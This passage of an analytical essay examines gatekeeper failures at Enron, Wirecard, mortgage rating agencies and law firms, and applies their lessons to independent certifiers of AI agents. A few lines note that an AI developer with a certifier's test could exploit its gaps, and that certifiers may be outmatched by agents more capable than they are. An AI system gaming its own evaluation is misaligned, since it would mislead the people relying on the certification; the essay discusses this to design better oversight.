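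Competition seems to work differently when issuers don't pay the new rating agency. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality* (Xia, 2014) reports that S&P's ratings of a company became more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones began to cover it. Egan-Jones cannot take the issuer's fee away from S&P, but it can make S&P look lax by publishing a lower rating. In that respect it resembles the back-checkers in Gujarat, except that it chooses which companies to cover.

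### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Auditors' performance is harder to measure than that of rating agencies, because bond defaults are public, while false accounts look like true ones until somebody exposes them. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out whose actions first led to its exposure. Nearly all the cases ended in settlements without an admission of wrongdoing, so some of the allegations may have been mistaken.

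Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, the press and regulators outside finance (such as industry regulators) 13% each, auditors 10%, and the SEC 7%. These figures understate what auditors do, because they omit cases where an auditor made a client correct its accounts before publication.

Auditors had poor incentives to expose fraud. Those who did were more likely to lose the client than those who didn't, and Dyck and colleagues found no significant evidence that they won other clients in return. This fits poorly with the theory that reputation rewards strict gatekeepers. Employees who exposed fraud often suffered more. Among cases with a named employee, 82% involved a claim that the person had been fired, had quit under pressure or had been given very different duties.

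Financial rewards made employees more likely to expose fraud. Under an American law on fraud against the government, a person who supplies relevant information can collect 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Such cases are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% in others. The successful claimants in the sample received $46.7 million on average. This is evidence for Cunningham's proposal to reward people who report problems, but it comes from insiders who already knew about the fraud, not from gatekeepers who had to find it.

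Auditors exposed 6% of the frauds that came to light before the Enron and WorldCom scandals and 24% afterwards, when a new auditing standard gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud. Their skill did not improve that much in that time, so many auditors could probably have found more fraud before. But the scandals also made everyone more suspicious, so it is difficult to credit the standard alone.

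### How much fraud nobody finds

The 216 cases include only frauds that came to light. To estimate undetected fraud, researchers need a group of companies that suddenly came under much closer scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their conduct. The collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal created such a group.

Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001. All of them then had to find a new auditor, who had every reason to distrust the old accounts, while journalists and short sellers (investors who bet on falling share prices) went looking for the next Enron. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, so the extra scrutiny could reveal them but could not have deterred them. If Andersen's clients had been about as honest as everyone else's, then

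share of fraud detected in normal times ≤ detected fraud rate at other companies ÷ detected fraud rate at former Andersen clients

For example, if 3% of the former Andersen clients turn out to have committed fraud but only 1% of the others do, at most a third of the fraud at the others has come to light. The result is an upper limit because even the new auditors will have missed some frauds. The estimate depends on what counts as fraud or misconduct:

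| Measure | Largest share detected in normal times |
| --- | --- |
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 29% |
| Corrections of published accounts, excluding clerical errors | 34% |
| All alleged securities fraud | 47% |
| Cases in which the SEC took accounting enforcement action | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues average the first two, where the experiment has the most statistical power, and conclude that about one fraud in three is detected (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). That implies that about 10% of large listed companies are committing securities fraud in any given year. In a 2014 draft, they estimated that one fraud in four was detected and that one company in seven was committing fraud, so the exact figures are uncertain.

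One objection to the estimate is that Andersen's clients may have been more prone to fraud than other companies. Dyck and colleagues reply that earlier studies found these clients corrected their accounts no more often than similar companies did, and that the courts overturned Andersen's conviction, which was for obstructing justice and not for bad auditing. A stronger objection is that suspicious auditors and lawyers may have treated doubtful accounting as fraud when they would have let it pass at another company. If so, some of the extra fraud came from stricter labelling, and the share of fraud that normally stays hidden is smaller than the estimate.

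### Inspecting the auditors

A regulator can judge an audit without waiting for a scandal by reviewing the auditor's files to see whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), created by Congress in 2002, does this. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it can fine auditors or bar them from auditing listed companies.

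The board found that the auditor had signed without enough evidence in 39% of the audits it reviewed in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. For the four biggest firms, the figure was 20%, down from 26%. Inspectors deliberately choose many audits that look risky, so these percentages do not describe audits in general. A deficiency also does not mean that the accounts were wrong, because accounts can be correct even when the auditor skipped a test.

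There is good evidence that inspection improves audits. Some countries refused to let the board's inspectors in, so a 2016 study by Phillip Lamoreaux could compare auditors the board could inspect with those it could not, among auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Those open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Clients chose and paid their auditors in both groups. The threat of inspection evidently made auditors more willing to deliver bad news, or made them look harder for it.

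The board depends on political support. The SEC appoints its members and approves its budget. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and hand its duties to the SEC, but the Senate did not keep the provision.

### Why AI certifiers have no comparable record

Even these large data sets can be misleading, because they count undetected failures as successes. Suppose that 10% of the agents a lenient certifier approves are dangerous, but their buyers notice only one failure in ten, so the certifier's recorded failure rate is 1%. Only 4% of the agents a strict certifier approves are dangerous, but its buyers are more careful and notice half of the failures, so its recorded rate is 2%. Anyone who compared these rates would choose the lenient certifier, even though the agents it approves are more likely to be dangerous.

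Clients also choose their gatekeepers, so a strict certifier may have a good record partly because careful developers prefer it. The best studies of ratings avoid this problem by comparing two agencies' opinions of the same bond, and the Andersen study avoids it because the clients had to leave. Two certifiers could likewise test the same AI agent. Comparing their reports would show which certifier was more lenient, but later failures would be needed to show which was right, just as Baghai and Becker needed defaults.

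No such list of later failures exists for AI. A bond has a fixed contract and a date on which the borrower must pay, whereas the developer can keep changing the hospital's payments agent. A company that corrects its accounts has to tell its investors, but a hospital that discovers a wrong payment has no general duty to tell other hospitals or to say who certified the agent. Certifiers also lack a common scale like the one that lets researchers compare S&P with Moody's.

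A register of certificates and failures would help, but it would have to be large. Suppose 2% of agents with developer-paid certificates cause a serious loss each year, compared with 1% of agents with buyer-paid certificates. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need to follow about 2,300 agents in each group for a year. If only a third of the losses were discovered, as with corporate fraud, they would need about 7,000 per group. Inspectors could start before any agent fails, by checking whether certifiers ran the tests they reported.

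## How auditors and rating agencies failed: Enron, mortgage securities and Wirecard

A register of failures could show how often certifiers approve bad agents, but not what they knew when they signed. Investigators have sometimes learned this about auditors and rating agencies, because large bankruptcies lead to subpoenas that uncover emails and meeting notes. The records are especially full for Enron and the mortgage securities of 2004 to 2007. The record on Wirecard, a German payments company, is thinner, but it includes a second firm's examination of the same books, which is rare.

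### What Arthur Andersen knew about Enron

Enron, a Houston energy trader, was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt on 2 December 2001. Deals with partnerships run by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, had inflated its reported earnings by almost $1 billion in a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*.

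Enron's auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. Andersen had earned $5.7 million for advice on Fastow's partnerships and a related one, so its auditors were judging structures that Enron had paid the firm to help design.

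Andersen knew that Enron was risky and put it in the "maximum" risk class in its yearly reviews. In February 1999 David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, briefed the audit committee of Enron's board, and wrote on his own copy of the notes: "Obviously, we are on board with all of these, but many push limits". Two years later, 14 senior partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflict of interest and described some of Enron's earnings as "intelligent gambling", but decided to keep the client. An email about the meeting mentioned that fees might reach $100 million a year.

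The SEC's *Complaint* (2008) against Duncan lists the points at which he could have refused. One concerned prepays, deals in which a bank paid Enron in advance for gas or oil to be delivered later. Such a deal would normally expose somebody to changes in the price. In Enron's version, the deliveries and payments ran in a circle through an entity the bank had set up, so price changes cancelled out. Enron got cash now and paid back more later, as with a loan, but reported the cash as income from its ordinary business. It raised more than $5 billion this way between 1997 and September 2001.

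Duncan wanted Enron to tell investors about the prepays and offered its managers wording that another client had used, but they rejected it. The SEC argued that he should then have insisted on disclosure, gone to the audit committee, and, if that failed, issued a qualified opinion, which warns readers that the auditor does not accept part of the accounts. He did none of these, and later settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations. If the SEC's account is right, this was capture, because Duncan had found the problem and had the power to report it.

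The flaws in the deals known as the Raptors were harder to spot. Enron wanted protection against a fall in the value of its investments and bought it from four entities, most of which had Enron's own stock as their main asset. They would therefore be least able to pay when Enron was in trouble. Enron could keep them off its books only if an outside investor had money at risk in each. The investor was one of Fastow's partnerships, which put $30 million into each Raptor, but under undisclosed oral agreements it got the money back before the protection began.

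Auditors cannot read an oral agreement, and an accounting scholar defended them by telling the Press Herald, "I don't think people comprehend how complex Enron was". But Andersen could see some of the payments. Three times, Enron paid $41 million for the right to sell its own stock at a fixed price, then settled the contract early, giving up the protection it had just bought. The partnership's return was over 130% within a short time. The SEC thought this should have made Duncan ask why Enron would do something so irrational. Andersen was partly outmatched on the Raptors, but it also failed to follow up on evidence it could see.

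### The expert whom Andersen overruled

Auditors can ask specialists about questions beyond their expertise, and Andersen had a unit for this, the Professional Standards Group. The Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999* reports that one of its members, Carl Bass, had been objecting to Enron's accounting since that year. When two of the Raptors could no longer cover their losses, Enron proposed to use the spare capacity of the other two. Bass and a colleague concluded that the rules did not allow this, but Duncan's team disregarded their conclusion, according to trial testimony in Fox News' *Andersen Partner Duncan Pushed the Rules*.

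Some of the audit team's memos then falsely recorded that Bass had agreed with aspects of the Raptors. Enron's managers had learned of his objections and complained. An Andersen executive wrote, "Client sees need to replace Carl", in a document quoted in Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed*. In March 2001 Andersen took Bass off Enron matters. AP's *Accountants, Texas Board Still at Odds Over Enron* reports that nearly a decade later the Texas licensing board stripped him of his licence over his work as an Enron auditor.

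Andersen's specialists had given the right answer on the Raptors' losses, so the firm was not outmatched on that question, at least. But the partner who managed the client could overrule them. Andersen had two further internal checks, a regional practice director and a second reviewing partner, but the SEC found that both approved the team's conclusions. All these people worked for the firm that stood to lose Enron's fees, so adding more of them did not add an independent opinion.

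Enron's board treated the involvement of its gatekeeper, Andersen, as a substitute for its own questions. Once or twice a year, Andersen told the audit committee that Enron's accounting carried a high risk of breaking the rules. But the committee's chairman recalled that when directors asked the auditors how they felt about the deals, "the usual expression was one of comfort". No director asked for a second opinion. According to the board's own inquiry, excerpted in Baird and Picker's *Enron* (2002), when management presented the first Raptor to the board's finance committee, it listed "accounting scrutiny" as the first risk and gave Andersen's review as a reason not to worry.

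### Why a large firm risked its reputation

Enron supplied about 0.6% of Andersen's roughly $9 billion in worldwide revenue. By the rule of thumb for a certifier with many clients, leniency made sense for the firm only if the chance of exposure was below 0.6%. But Andersen left the decision to Duncan, who had led the Enron audit since 1997, and losing the client would have hurt him far more than the average partner.

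This does not explain why such failures became common in the late 1990s. Companies corrected their published accounts an average of 49 times a year between 1990 and 1997, and 156 times in 2000, according to Knowledge at Wharton's report of a talk by John Coffee. Coffee's *Understanding Enron* argues that the expected cost of giving in to managers fell while the expected benefit rose. The cost fell because the Supreme Court ended investors' right to sue those who merely aided a securities fraud in 1994, and Congress made class actions harder to bring in 1995. The benefit rose because auditors were earning more from consulting, so pleasing a client was worth more.

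His second explanation was the stock-market bubble. When prices keep rising, investors stop caring whether a gatekeeper is careful, and managers see a strict one as a nuisance. As late as October 2001, 16 of the 17 brokers' analysts who covered Enron rated it a buy or strong buy.

The explanations imply different remedies. If gatekeepers failed because liability had weakened, legislators could strengthen it again. If the bubble was to blame, careful gatekeepers will lose their commercial value in every boom, just when investors most need them. We can't tell from Enron which explanation is right, because liability weakened and prices rose in the same years. Restatements may also have increased partly because the SEC had become stricter about accounts.

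### The end of Andersen and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

As the investigation advanced, Andersen staff in Houston destroyed Enron documents, and in March 2002 the Justice Department indicted the whole firm. Andersen's lawyers had warned that prosecution could destroy a business with 28,000 partners and employees and 2,300 audit clients, or 17% of all public companies. A jury convicted the firm that June, and the prosecution largely destroyed it, as the lawyers had warned. Accounting Today's *Andersen Conviction Reversed* reports that little of the firm was left by the time the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the verdict.

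Andersen thus lost its reputational capital, as a lenient gatekeeper should according to the theory. But most of the people harmed by this had never worked on Enron. The SEC did not bar Duncan from practising before it until 2008, and one of the partners who had approved his decisions could apply for reinstatement after two years. Andersen's collapse may also have weakened the threat to other audit firms. With only four large firms left, prosecutors had reason to avoid destroying another, and in 2005 they let KPMG settle a criminal case over illegal tax shelters without a conviction.

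Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The act restricted consulting by auditors, gave the audit committee control of the auditor and created the inspection board described earlier. It also made the lead partner leave each client after five years, and barred firms from auditing a company whose top financial officers had recently been on the firm's audit staff. That last rule addresses the kind of favour Tirole wrote about, such as defence contractors hiring civil servants. Chief executives had to certify their accounts personally, and auditors of larger companies had to report on internal controls.

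Under these rules, Andersen could not have sold Enron most of the consulting, and Duncan would eventually have had to hand over the client. But Enron would still have paid its auditor, and nothing in the Act gives an internal specialist like Bass the final decision. In *Enron and the Dark Side of Shareholder Value*, Bratton complained in 2002 that the reform debate did not confront the problem of capture.

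In 2018, KPMG executives faced criminal charges for obtaining confidential lists of the audits that the board's inspectors were about to review. Coffee (2019), in *Why Do Auditors Fail?*, notes that the press called this "stealing the final exam".

### How risky mortgages became AAA securities

Auditors at Enron had rules to apply. The agencies that rated mortgage securities had to forecast, and much depended on one assumption.

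A bank would buy several thousand home loans and, as with a CDO, sell the income in tranches. The lowest tranche absorbed the first losses, so investors in the top tranche lost money only if losses were very large. A pool of risky loans could therefore support a fairly safe security. The safe part can be larger when the loans are less likely to default together.

Suppose a pool contains 100 equal loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and a defaulted loan pays nothing. The top tranche loses money only if more than 20 loans default.

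| How the loans behave | Chance that any one loan defaults | Chance that the top tranche loses money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each loan defaults independently | 5% | About 1 in 50 million |
| There is a 1-in-20 chance of a national fall in house prices, in which 40% of loans default; otherwise about 3% do | 5% | About 1 in 20 |

Individually, the loans are equally risky in both rows. An analyst who assessed every borrower perfectly would still badly misjudge the top tranche's risk if she was wrong about how likely the loans were to default together.

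The agencies had little evidence on this. American house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide since the 1930s, and many of the loans were of new kinds, including subprime loans, made to borrowers with poor credit records. The problem was worse for CDOs that bought the lower tranches of many mortgage securities. Agencies typically rated about 80% of such a CDO AAA, on the theory that tranches from different pools would not all fail at once, although in a national downturn they would. Gary Witt, a former managing director at Moody's, told the government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that Moody's had too few past defaults to measure the connection, so it asked its analysts to judge how closely related the securities were.

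The rating agencies could have refused to rate securities whose risks they could not measure, or demanded a much larger cushion below the AAA tranche, even though they seem to have been outmatched, like nearly everyone else.

### What the banks and the agencies' staff knew

The agencies made their models available to the banks that created the securities, so that a bank could see why it got a rating and plan accordingly. But a banker could also run a draft pool of loans through the model, swap some for cheaper ones and try again until the pool only just earned the rating he wanted.

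Any gap in the model then became a source of profit. In *The Big Short* (2010), the journalist Michael Lewis describes how the agencies looked at the average credit score of a pool's borrowers. A pool in which everyone scores 615 has the same average as one in which half score 550 and half 680, but the second may have many more defaults, because the low scorers can add more defaults than the high scorers avoid. An AI developer with a copy of the certifier's test could exploit the test's gaps in the same way.

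A bank that disliked the result could also go to another agency. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the report of a two-year inquiry by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, attributes the inaccurate ratings to the drive for market share and pressure from banks, as well as to poor models and too few staff. In May 2004 an S&P employee reported losing a large mortgage deal to Moody's because S&P had required a bigger cushion against losses. That August, colleagues arranged to discuss changing the criteria for CDOs "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals". When Moody's share of CDO deals fell from over 98% to 94%, a manager there asked whether this was cause for concern.

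Some staff did not believe in the ratings. In 2007 one S&P analyst told another that the model missed half the risk of a deal. When her colleague said they shouldn't rate it, she replied that S&P rated every deal, and that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". In December 2006 another employee hoped that he and his colleagues would be "wealthy and retired" before the whole structure fell down. The firm's reputation does little to restrain an employee who hopes to retire before the collapse.

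The experience of Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, suggests that the agencies' ignorance was partly a choice. In 2001 he asked for data on the individual loans behind a CDO, and a senior colleague called the request "TOTALLY UNREASONABLE" but still insisted on a rating. Raiter later testified that his group had developed a better model, using data on many more loans, but that S&P did not adopt it while he was there. An agency whose sales did not depend on accuracy had little reason to pay for a better model. In that sense capture helped keep the agencies outmatched, and an AI certifier with the same incentives might never build the tests it needs.

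The emails call for some caution, because Senate staff picked them from a very large number of documents to make a case, and one analyst's sarcastic remark is not company policy. They are more convincing alongside what the agencies did. According to Insurance Journal (2011), the Senate panel found that agencies kept giving top ratings for months after the housing market had begun to collapse, then downgraded securities in bulk in July 2007. Over 90% of the AAA ratings on subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 and 2007 eventually fell below investment grade. Griffin and Tang found that an agency approved larger AAA tranches than its own model allowed, which also suggests more than an honest mistake about house prices.

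### What the Dodd-Frank Act changed and left alone

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an SEC office that examines rating agencies every year. It also required regulators to remove ratings from their rules, so that fewer investors would have to buy securities that agencies rated as safe. The Senate subcommittee had identified this obligation as one source of pressure for inflated ratings.

Congress also tried to increase the agencies' liability by repealing an exemption that had protected them from being sued as experts when a bond's offering documents quoted their ratings. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote them. Because SEC rules required ratings in the documents for some bonds, such as those backed by car loans, sales of these bonds were at risk of stopping. The SEC quickly promised not to enforce the requirement, and later extended the promise indefinitely. The agencies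 therefore kept both their business and most of their protection. When the market can't do without gatekeepers' approval, they can refuse to give it under new liability rules, a practical difficulty that the theory of gatekeeper liability tends to leave out.

S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle government lawsuits, and Moody's agreed to pay about $864 million in 2017. But Moody's had earned $887 million from rating structured securities in 2006 alone.

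Issuers still choose and pay the agencies, because the SEC never used the Act's plan to have someone else assign them. The three largest agencies had issued about 98% of ratings before the reform, and they still dominate the market. The SEC also remains barred from regulating how agencies arrive at their ratings. Raiter (2010), in *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter*, named the lack of SEC oversight as the first cause of the failure, and the bar leaves much of that problem in place. One reason for the bar is that a government that dictated methods might become responsible for the results and would make every agency wrong in the same way. But inspectors can therefore check only whether an agency followed its model, not whether the model was any good.

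### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard processed card payments and was for a time one of the 30 companies in Germany's main share index. According to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023), the company became insolvent in June 2020 after disclosing that half of its revenue and €1.9 billion of its cash did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade.

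The fraud relied on partner companies that supposedly handled payments in countries where Wirecard had no licence. Wirecard said the money they earned for it was in accounts held by a trustee, first in Singapore and later in the Philippines. Checking a bank balance is one of the simplest tasks in auditing. The auditor writes to the bank, which replies directly, so the client cannot alter the answer. The Financial Times reported that EY did not get this confirmation from the Singapore bank for the 2016 to 2018 audits, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

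Others had been suspicious for years. The Financial Times began questioning Wirecard's accounts in 2015, and in 2016 short sellers published a report accusing the company of fraud. In 2019 the newspaper used documents from a whistleblower in Wirecard's Singapore office to describe faked contracts. It then reported that many customers listed by one important partner did not seem to exist. Germany's financial regulator sided with Wirecard, banning new bets against its shares for two months and filing a criminal complaint against two of the paper's journalists.

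The journalists and short sellers had much less access than EY, which could demand any document. But they gained from exposing a fraud, while EY risked losing a client and raising doubts about its earlier opinions. This matches Dyck and colleagues' finding that employees and the press each exposed more frauds than auditors did.

*Germany's APAS drops the hammer on Wirecard's auditor, EY* (The Millennial Source, 2023) quotes EY's defence that it had faced a "collusive fraud". An auditor can be deceived when a client, a trustee and business partners all forge documents for one another. But the defence is much weaker on the cash, because when EY asked two Philippine banks about the balances in 2020, they replied that the documents were false and Wirecard was not a customer, and the fraud ended within days.

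It is harder to tell whether EY was captured than whether Andersen was. No published document shows that any EY partner knew the money was missing. Germany's audit regulator, APAS, found that EY had breached its professional duties in the 2016 to 2018 audits, but did not formally decide whether EY had acted intentionally or negligently. The evidence shows that EY had the skill and authority to do a simple test and did not do it. The reason could have been fear of upsetting the client, habit or misplaced trust.

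APAS fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies. It also fined five auditors between €23,000 and €300,000. The ban exempted contract renewals, according to Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*, so EY could keep its existing clients. Losing clients such as Commerzbank probably hurt EY more than the fine, so it did suffer for its damaged reputation, but only after the money had gone.

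### What KPMG did differently

In October 2019, after the reports about missing customers, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG to carry out a special audit. Six months later, KPMG reported that it could not verify that the 2016–2018 revenue from the partner companies was real. It also had too little evidence that about €1 billion was in the trustee's accounts.

Wirecard paid for this audit too, so who paid cannot explain why KPMG was more forthcoming than EY. The two firms had different jobs. EY had to give an opinion on the accounts as a whole, and withholding approval might have brought the company down. KPMG had to investigate specific allegations and report what it found, so "could not verify" was an acceptable answer. KPMG also had no earlier opinions to defend and no yearly audit contract to lose.

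KPMG also had the advantage of starting after journalists had publicly shown where to look, which complicates the comparison. It did not declare Wirecard a fraud, and Wirecard's managers told investors that the audit had produced no incriminating evidence. But KPMG's report made it very difficult for EY to accept the same documents again.

A hospital could ask a certifier for a similar report on its payments agent, rather than asking whether the agent is safe. The hospital could list claims, such as that the agent never pays a changed bank account without a second check, and the certifier would mark each one as confirmed, refuted or impossible to verify. The last category would be especially useful, because if the developer restricted access, the report would show many claims as impossible to verify.

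### An auditor that skipped the audits

A more recent case suggests that some auditors still don't audit, even after the reforms. In May 2024 the SEC shut down BF Borgers, a small Colorado firm with very many listed clients, including Donald Trump's media company. The SEC found that the firm had failed to meet the required standards in audits and reviews used in more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023. Staff copied the previous period's working papers, changed the dates, and recorded planning meetings and approvals by a second reviewer that never happened. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, $2 million, and the SEC permanently suspended both from practising before it.

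Borgers's clients needed a signature, and he could supply it cheaply by leaving out the audit work. This did not require him to know about any particular fraud, or his clients to hide one. Coffee had described this kind of market in 2019, arguing that if managers prefer a deferential and perfunctory audit, auditors cannot compete on quality, so they compete by cutting costs. The Gujarat auditors who charged too little to cover a proper pollution test seem to have competed in the same way.

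All this happened under Sarbanes-Oxley. Borgers was registered with the inspection board, which had inspected the firm and criticised its audits, yet it went on signing accounts. Regulators did eventually stop the firm, without waiting for an Enron-sized bankruptcy, and they could prove the case because auditors must keep working papers. An AI certifier with no duty to keep records of its tests could do the same and leave much less evidence.

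### From mechanism to frequency

These histories are especially useful because they show the order of events. A study of fees and restatements might find that auditors with large consulting contracts are more lenient, but it could not show, as Enron's records do, a specialist giving the right advice, the client complaining and the firm removing him. The histories also help in judging remedies. Rotating the lead partner would have removed Duncan from the Enron audit, for example, but a rule requiring auditors to write directly to banks would have done more at Wirecard.

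These cases cannot show how often gatekeepers fail in these ways. Investigators study companies that collapsed, and warning signs look obvious in hindsight. Andersen classed Enron as a maximum-risk client, but we can't judge how much that label should have alarmed the partners without knowing how many other clients had it and came to no harm. Coffee called Enron "maddeningly idiosyncratic" and warned that on its own it could not prove a systematic failure.

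Case histories also probably overstate how often gatekeepers fail because they are captured rather than outmatched. Capture leaves evidence, such as an overruled memo or an email about market share, but a gatekeeper that noticed nothing leaves an ordinary file with a clean opinion. If the client's deception is good enough, nobody reopens that file. The most outmatched gatekeepers may therefore be missing from the record, which is a particular problem when using it to predict how certifiers will fare against AI agents that are better than they are at the task.

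## How law firms failed as gatekeepers

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, sometimes relied on gatekeepers of its own. *Corporate Fraud* (Koniak, 2003) reports that Andersen would not sign off the accounting for some of Enron's deals until Enron produced two legal opinions from its outside lawyers. Those lawyers could have stopped the deals by refusing to write the opinions. But lawyers are the hardest professionals to use as gatekeepers, because their duty is to the client, whereas an auditor has a duty to the investors who read the accounts.

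### Loyal to the client, needed by everyone else

*A Changing Role for Lawyers in a Post-Enron World?* (Perschbacher, 2002) points out that lawyers do not have the public duties of care, disclosure and independence that auditors have. Cunningham also puts the two professions at opposite ends of a spectrum of involvement in deals, because lawyers take the lead in designing a deal and drafting the disclosures, while auditors test what others have prepared. A lawyer who gives an opinion on a deal may therefore be judging her own design.

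*Is There a Role for Lawyers in Preventing Future Enrons?* (Fisch and Rosen, 2003) describes two views of a lawyer's job. The lawyer can be a "hired gun" who helps the client as far as the law allows, or a gatekeeper who sometimes refuses even lawful instructions and may have to act against a client's wrongdoing. State ethics rules mostly followed the first view. At the time, 37 states allowed lawyers to reveal a client's secrets to prevent a criminal fraud, but only four required it, and nine states and the District of Columbia forbade it.

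Alicia Patterson Foundation's *In Whose Best Interests* describes a lawyer at the firm Jones Day whose building had a branch of Lincoln Savings & Loan in the lobby. A sign there promoted bonds sold by Lincoln's parent company. He had worked for both companies and knew the bonds were likely to be a bad investment, but he had to keep his clients' secrets. The bonds later became worthless. He fits the definition of a captured gatekeeper because loyalty to his clients kept him quiet, although his profession required that loyalty.

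### Kaye Scholer and Lincoln Savings

Charles Keating controlled Lincoln Savings, a thrift (a kind of savings bank) in Irvine, California. The government insured its deposits, so its failure in 1989 cost taxpayers $2.6 billion. The New York law firm Kaye Scholer spoke for Lincoln during a long federal examination before the collapse. The head of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the regulator that later charged the firm, said it refused to let the examiners see Lincoln's records or talk to its staff. The Los Angeles Times article *Lincoln Savings' Law Firm to Pay U.S. $41 Million* (1992) reports his complaint that the lawyers had treated the examination like a criminal case.

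The OTS also accused the firm of deceiving regulators by vouching for Lincoln's lending while knowing it had serious problems. The Los Angeles Times' *Lincoln Warned on Unsafe Loans, Letters Show* reports that one of the firm's lawyers had written to Lincoln to praise improvements in its loan files but warn about poor documentation. The firm had also helped Lincoln with those files, so it was partly defending its own work when it defended them.

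Kaye Scholer replied that it had to keep its client's information confidential. That duty would excuse silence about Lincoln's weaknesses, but the ethics rules also forbid lawyers to make false statements to outsiders. The case therefore depended on whether the firm had kept quiet or misled the examiners, and no court decided that question. In March 1992 the OTS demanded $275 million and froze the firm's assets. Within a week, Kaye Scholer settled for $41 million, nearly twice the figure under discussion six months earlier, and two partners accepted lifetime bans from representing federally insured banks and thrifts. In *Neither Evaders nor Apologists*, Fisher (1998) argues that the freeze may have forced the firm to settle without a chance to defend itself. He accepts that the conduct, if proved, would have broken well-understood rules.

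The wider dispute was about whom a thrift's lawyer works for. Harris Weinstein, the OTS's chief counsel, had suggested in 1990 that such lawyers owe the government a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty of loyalty, because it bears potentially unlimited losses if the thrift fails. *Nibbling on the Chancellor's Toesies* (Fisher, 1993) objects that a lawyer would owe loyalty to both sides whenever the thrift and its regulator disagreed, and that lawyers worried about their own liability cannot give detached advice. *Understanding Kaye Scholer* (Combs, 1994) traces the conflict to different ideas of the client. Adversarial law presumes that citizens have their own interests, which the state must take into account, while the OTS saw thrifts as a means to its own goals.

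Fisher and Combs have the stronger argument about fiduciary duty, but the examiners had a good complaint that did not depend on that duty. A regulator can allow for the bias in an advocate's letter if it can also read the loan files, but it has nothing to check the letter against when the advocate controls access to the files.

Jones Day agreed in 1993 to pay even more, $51 million, to settle claims that it had helped Keating keep control of Lincoln while knowing that he was looting it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Law Firm to Pay $51 Million in Keating Case* (1993).

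### Vinson & Elkins at Enron

Vinson & Elkins, a Houston law firm, earned up to $40 million a year from Enron. It helped structure the partnerships and other entities that Enron used to make its accounts look better, and drafted Enron's disclosures about them. It also wrote "true sale" opinions, which conclude that a company has really sold an asset rather than borrowed against it.

Other firms approved parts of the same business. The accounting for the circular prepay deals, for example, required the entity between Enron and the bank to be independent of the bank. Koniak writes that lawyers assured J.P. Morgan that its entity, Mahonia, was legally independent. But a lawyer who served as Mahonia's trustee, director and counsel had identified himself as J.P. Morgan's lawyer when he set it up.

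In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". She wanted outside lawyers to investigate, but not Vinson & Elkins, because it had given opinions on some of the deals. Enron hired the firm anyway. Enron's general counsel, James Derrick, a former Vinson & Elkins partner, agreed with the firm that it would not second-guess Andersen's accounting or analyse every transaction. The firm would only check whether Watkins had raised new facts that called for a broader investigation.

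*Understanding Enron's Transactions II* (Baird and Picker, 2002) reproduces the firm's report of 15 October 2001. The firm's lawyers had interviewed two Andersen partners and nine people at Enron, including Watkins and the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, but no former employees or outside investors in the partnerships.

Watkins had heard that Fastow's partnership got back, through a cash fee, its whole investment in the Raptors, the entities that supposedly protected Enron against losses. Fastow and Enron's chief accountant told the lawyers that the fees were small, but volunteered that the partnership had received at least its original investment from each Raptor through the early settlement of a contract on Enron's shares. So Watkins was wrong about the fee but right that the partnership had its money back. The lawyers recorded the settlement, noted that Andersen was comfortable with it,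 and wrote that her allegations lacked "any solid basis".

Vinson & Elkins concluded that Enron's partnership deals had "bad cosmetics" and could attract lawsuits, but did not need a wider investigation. The next day, Enron cut its shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion, partly because of the partnerships, the Los Angeles Times' *Vinson & Elkins' Turn in the Enron Spotlight* reports.

Max Hendrick, the partner who wrote the report, later defended it at the trial of Lay and Enron's former chief executive. Los Angeles Times' *Enron’s Law Firm Conducted Cursory Probe, Witness Says* reports that he denied conducting a whitewash and said outsiders would have needed more time, while Lay and Derrick wanted a quick answer. He also testified that Vinson & Elkins was not independent enough to run a full investigation and would have had to step aside if Enron wanted one. Vinson & Elkins was therefore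 deciding whether Enron should hire another firm to examine work that Vinson & Elkins had helped with.

Each gatekeeper could also point to another. Andersen relied on lawyers' opinions about some deals and on Enron's own account of their business purpose. The lawyers, in turn, were reassured by Andersen's approval. Enron's board could cite both firms, although neither had independently checked everything the other relied on.

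### Did the lawyers know?

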